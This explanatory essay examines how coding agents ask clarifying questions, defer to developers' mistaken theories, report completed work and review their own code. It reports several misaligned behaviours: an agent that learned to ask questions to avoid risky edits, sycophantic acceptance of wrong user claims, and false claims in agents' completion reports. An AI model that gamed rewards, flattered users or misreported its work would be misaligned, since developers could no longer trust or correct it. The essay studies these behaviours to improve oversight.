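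The results look much worse when an agent can't work out the missing facts. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) created 300 tasks, each with three to five gaps that an agent could not fill by searching. One database task asked for a count of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Other tasks contained contradictory requirements.

Given all the facts, the four models tested solved between 67% and 85% of the software engineering tasks within three attempts. When the models had to ask for the missing facts, they solved between 1% and 9%.

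That collapse is partly due to the test design, since an agent had to resolve every gap to pass. An agent that noticed each gap 35% of the time would notice all four in a typical task only about 1.5% of the time. The share of gaps that agents asked about is more informative, but it was still low at 24% to 36%. Between 26% and 57% of their questions addressed one of the planted gaps.

Most gaps also became apparent only after the agent started work. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the data and 11% when it had only the description. A round of questions at the planning stage would therefore miss many gaps, so the agent has to ask during the run, when the developer may have turned to something else.

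To discourage both silence and pestering, Trinh and colleagues score an agent by combining its precision *P*, the share of its questions that address a gap, with its recall *R*, the share of gaps it asks about:

2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

An agent that asked 50 questions to resolve four gaps out of five would have a recall of 80% but a score of only 14.5%. Training a fairly small model on a reward based on this score improved both its questions and its success rate, and the improvement carried over between database and software tasks. Such a reward might also have kept Cursor's Composer from learning to ask questions to put off risky edits.

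### Interruptions and wrong assumptions

Questions help an agent avoid wrong assumptions, but too many waste the developer's time. The earlier formula for when a check is worthwhile, *p* × *d* × *L* > *c*, also applies to questions. Here *p* is the chance that the agent's assumption is wrong, *d* is the chance that the developer's answer would correct it, *L* is the loss from a wrong assumption, and *c* is the loss from the interruption.

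Suppose an agent doesn't know whether to number renamed photographs from zero or one. If it has a 30% chance of guessing wrong and a wrong guess takes two minutes to redo, asking saves at most 36 seconds on average, which is not worth a five-minute interruption. Now suppose it is unsure whether a retry could repeat a payment. Even if the chance of harm is only 5%, asking saves four and a half hours on average when the harm would waste 100 hours and the developer answers correctly 90% of the time.

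*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five setups of OpenCode, Claude Code and Codex on 69 families of software deployment and operations tasks based on real incidents. When instructions left the target unclear, agents often acted on the wrong one. Cues about how much damage a mistake could do had little effect on their behaviour.

Developers may not mind sensible questions. In the user studies for *Curiosity by Design* (2025), people strongly preferred a coding assistant that asked about vague requests to ordinary ones that did not. Claude Code already stops to ask more often than people interrupt it. But people's preference for an assistant that asks questions doesn't show that they checked its code more closely.

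The main reason to doubt that questions will break the loop is that *d* may be low. The simulated users in these studies always had the right answer, whereas a developer with a mistaken theory will repeat it. If the agent had asked the shop's developer whether the database was causing the timeouts, the developer would have said yes, and *d* would have been close to zero. The developer's request was also complete but mistaken, so an agent that asks only about missing information might have proceeded without asking.

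If the agent included evidence in its question, *d* could be much higher. The agent could have reported that the database responds in 4 milliseconds while the payment company takes up to 40 seconds, and then asked whether it should still repeat the whole checkout. A developer would find it hard to answer that without reconsidering the diagnosis.

### Turning a claim into a question

An agent without such evidence may still be able to treat the developer's theory with more suspicion. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) found in *Ask Don't Tell* that the form of a message has a large effect on sycophancy. They wrote 40 questions on debatable topics, such as whether al dente pasta is better than soft pasta, and turned each into matching statements. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no sycophancy when responding to the questions, but considerably more when responding to the statements.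 Their answers became more sycophantic as the user sounded more certain, and "I believe" produced more sycophancy than "the user believes".

The researchers then compared remedies. In their statistical model, where lower numbers mean less sycophancy, answers to statements scored 1.13 with no remedy. Telling the AI model not to be sycophantic lowered the score to 0.51. Telling it to rewrite the statement as a question before answering lowered the score to 0.16, and having a separate AI model do the rewriting lowered it to −0.55. In that last case, the model that answered never received the user's opinion, so it had much less to agree with.

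For coding, this suggests rephrasing "the database is slow, so add a retry" as "is the database causing the timeouts?" before the agent starts. The agent can investigate that question by opening the logs. In XYEval, Wu and colleagues warned agents to evaluate users' suggestions critically, but this helped only partly, so a more effective remedy than a plain instruction would be useful.

Dubois and colleagues, however, tested questions about hobbies, relationships and health, not code. These questions had no clear answers, so a less sycophantic reply was not necessarily more accurate. Language models graded the replies, and two of the graders, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were also among the models being tested. Rewriting can also discard useful evidence, because it removes the developer's confidence along with the opinion. A developer who moved the database last week, for example, may be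 confident that it caused the problem and have good reason to be.

### What companies say their models should do

OpenAI publishes its intentions for its models in the Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, October 2026) says that models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not cover, while staying faithful to what people intend.

When a developer has a bad plan, the new Spec recommends that the model warn them and then respect their decision. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that tells the model to consider what the user would want after learning of "overlooked consequences" or taking more time to decide. The model can raise such points, but it should not act on its own prediction of what the user would eventually decide. Under this guidance, the shop's agent should have mentioned the risk of double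 charges, then added the retry if the developer still wanted it. The warning would have restored the failure cue and left the decision to the developer.

The guidance helps only if the agent notices the risk, and most of the deference in XYEval came from agents that accepted the suggestion without evaluating it.

Developers can also turn off some of these behaviours. Mowshowitz notes that the instruction to control and communicate side effects is now a default that users can override. A developer who is tired of warnings could tell the assistant to stop giving them, and it would then object less because of the developer's own habits. This would directly support the loop's fourth premise, though no developer has to do it.

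Anthropic's counterpart to the Spec is a constitution for its Claude models. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with the Spec's rules of action. Emphasising character presumably leaves the model more discretion over when to object, which makes it even more important to measure what the model does.

Neither document is evidence of how a model behaves. OpenAI acknowledged that its current models do not fully reflect the new Spec, according to *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) used 596 short test conversations to measure how well OpenAI's models followed an earlier version of the Spec. Compliance rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and was 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking.

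These figures give little idea of how often a coding agent objects to a mistaken plan. The conversations were simple and everyday and did not include agents at work, and Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously. GPT-5 Thinking graded the responses and also got the highest score. The XYEval results are more relevant to coding.

### A more useful completion report

An agent that never objected during the work can still give the developer a reason to check at the end. The shop's agent might have finished with this message:

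> Done. Checkout now retries when it times out. All tests pass.

All of that is true, but it gives the developer no reason to open the diff. A useful report would cover what the agent tested, what it did not test and which of the developer's claims it took on trust. For example:

> Checkout now restarts up to three times when it times out. I added a test in which the database fails once and then recovers. It passes, as do the existing tests. I did not test a timeout while the payment company is still confirming a payment. Each retry repeats the payment step, so a customer could be charged twice. I assumed that the database causes the timeouts, and did not open the checkout logs, which record how long each step takes.

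The second message takes perhaps 20 seconds longer to read, and it directs the developer to two specific checks.

Some parts of this report are harder for the agent to write than others. To write "not tested", it has to identify the payment problem, and if it had done so, it might have written safer code in the first place. The last part is easier because the agent only has to compare the developer's claims with the files it opened. It could report that it had not read the logs even if it had no sign that anything was wrong. An agent that is poor at finding mistakes could therefore still give the developer a useful failure cue.

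A report like this is useful only if it is honest. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes the Spec's standard of honesty as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. But Yang and colleagues found that agents' reports often contain false claims. The coding tool should therefore fill in the list of tests from its own record of the commands that ran, and the agent should explain only what that record can't show.

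It is less clear how much such a report would change what developers check. A report that names a risk might prompt the kind of targeted check that worked best in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. But an incomplete report might create false confidence, as partial comments did in the study by Kaufman and colleagues. A developer who reads about two untested cases might assume there are no others.

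Researchers could test this by giving developers the same faulty change with one of three reports: the bare message, a report naming the untested case that contains the defect, or a report naming a different case. If developers found the defect more often with the second report than with the bare message, naming a risk would help. If they found it less often with the third than with the bare message, an incomplete report would be drawing their attention away from what it left out.

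### Reviewers with different blind spots

A second check by an AI needs no effort from the developer, so companies have an obvious reason to automate it. But an agent reviewing its own code starts with the assumptions that produced it. In the shop, the conversation already contained the theory about the database, along with an approved plan and a passing test that were both based on it. If asked for a review in the same conversation, the agent would probably check whether the retry worked as planned, which it did.

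Starting a new conversation removes that history, but the reviewer may still read the same saved notes, and the same model may miss the same kinds of defect. *Unlocking Model Potentials Through Adaptive Multi-Agent Scaffolding for Efficient Issue Resolution* (2026) argues that mistakes can spread even in multi-agent systems when a lead agent collects the other agents' summaries, because an error in one summary affects every later decision. In the paper's own design, agents exchange messages without sharing a full history, and the paper favours keeping the agent that validates a fix independent of the one that wrote it.

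An example with invented figures shows why reviewers' independence matters more than their number. Suppose 10% of an agent's changes contain a defect, and a reviewer catches 80% of the defects it can recognise.

| Defects remaining, as a share of all changes | One reviewer | Two reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers can recognise every defect | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| Reviewers share the writer's blind spot for half of them | 6.0% | 5.2% |

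If two reviewers tend to miss the same errors, the second is nearly useless. A company would do better to give a single reviewer different information, such as the logs and the rule that customers pay only once, and to withhold the writer's explanation of the fix.

Edwards and Schuster got better results with a separate agent, which is some evidence that dividing the work helps. But that agent looked for missing information instead of reviewing finished code, so their result does not show how many defects a separate reviewer would catch. Reviewers can also create work. Jiang and colleagues cite research in which an AI reviewer in real use slowed pull requests and led to unnecessary corrections.

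Many companies nevertheless let agents review their own code. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 47% of respondents to a survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, said their organisations relied on AI coding agents to review the code those agents had written. The survey covered 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Their answers don't show how independent the reviews were, since an organisation might use the same agent in a new session, with different instructions or with another model.

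CodeRabbit sponsored the survey. It sells AI code review and benefits from the idea that agents should not check themselves. The answers are also people's impressions of their own organisations. They suggest that self-review is common, but the exact share is somewhat uncertain.

Human review may only partly make up for the weakness of self-review. In the same survey, 82% said developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code before merging it, and 74% said a person always or usually verified what an AI review tool flagged. But verifying flags catches only the tool's false alarms, not the defects it misses. The manual review may not be very thorough either, as 58% said they understood the intent of the code but not every detail, and another 11% mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests.

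Only 22% of respondents said their organisations tracked defects that reached production, so few of these organisations could tell whether their reviews were working or whether automated reviewers were making people complacent. CodeRabbit told Kerner that it tracks the defects each of its engineers introduces. Most of its low-risk changes go out without human review, but engineers who release risky changes without requesting a review must have their changes reviewed until their record improves. Because this policy is based on the defects engineers introduce, a run of approvals without comment would not be enough to reduce checking. It would work less well for silent defects, which can take months to appear in anyone's record.

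### Objections that developers stop reading

Questions, objections, reports and reviews all take up the developer's limited attention. An assistant that raises more concerns may flag more mistaken requests but still prevent fewer mistakes, if the developer becomes less likely to look into each flag.

Suppose an agent objects to 40% of mistaken requests and its objections are usually right, so the developer investigates 90% of them. The developer then investigates 36% of the mistakes. A more sensitive agent might object to 80% of mistaken requests but also to many sound ones. If the developer responded by investigating only 30% of its objections, they would investigate 24% of the mistakes.

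These numbers are invented, but the danger is realistic. In the tests by Trinh and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions during software engineering tasks, and only 26% of them addressed a planted gap. Some of the other questions may have been reasonable, but a developer who found three-quarters of the questions useless would soon skim them, as people do with unhelpful code highlights and frequent warnings.

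The simplest protection is for the assistant to object with evidence, since a developer can judge a line from a log much faster than a general worry. The assistant could also stop and wait for an answer when a mistake might charge customers or delete data, and put smaller doubts in the completion report. Current agents may need specific rules to do this, because the possible damage had little effect on their behaviour in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*.

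An agent should also be able to drop an objection once the developer has answered it. Repeating the point gives the developer a reason to write a standing instruction against objections, which would also suppress justified objections in every later session.

A company deciding how readily its agent should object could randomly assign developers to versions with different thresholds for objecting. It could then plant mistaken requirements in the developers' tasks and count how many they corrected. It should also count how many developers turned the objections off, because a version that catches the most mistakes in its first week may catch none after a month if developers have disabled its objections.
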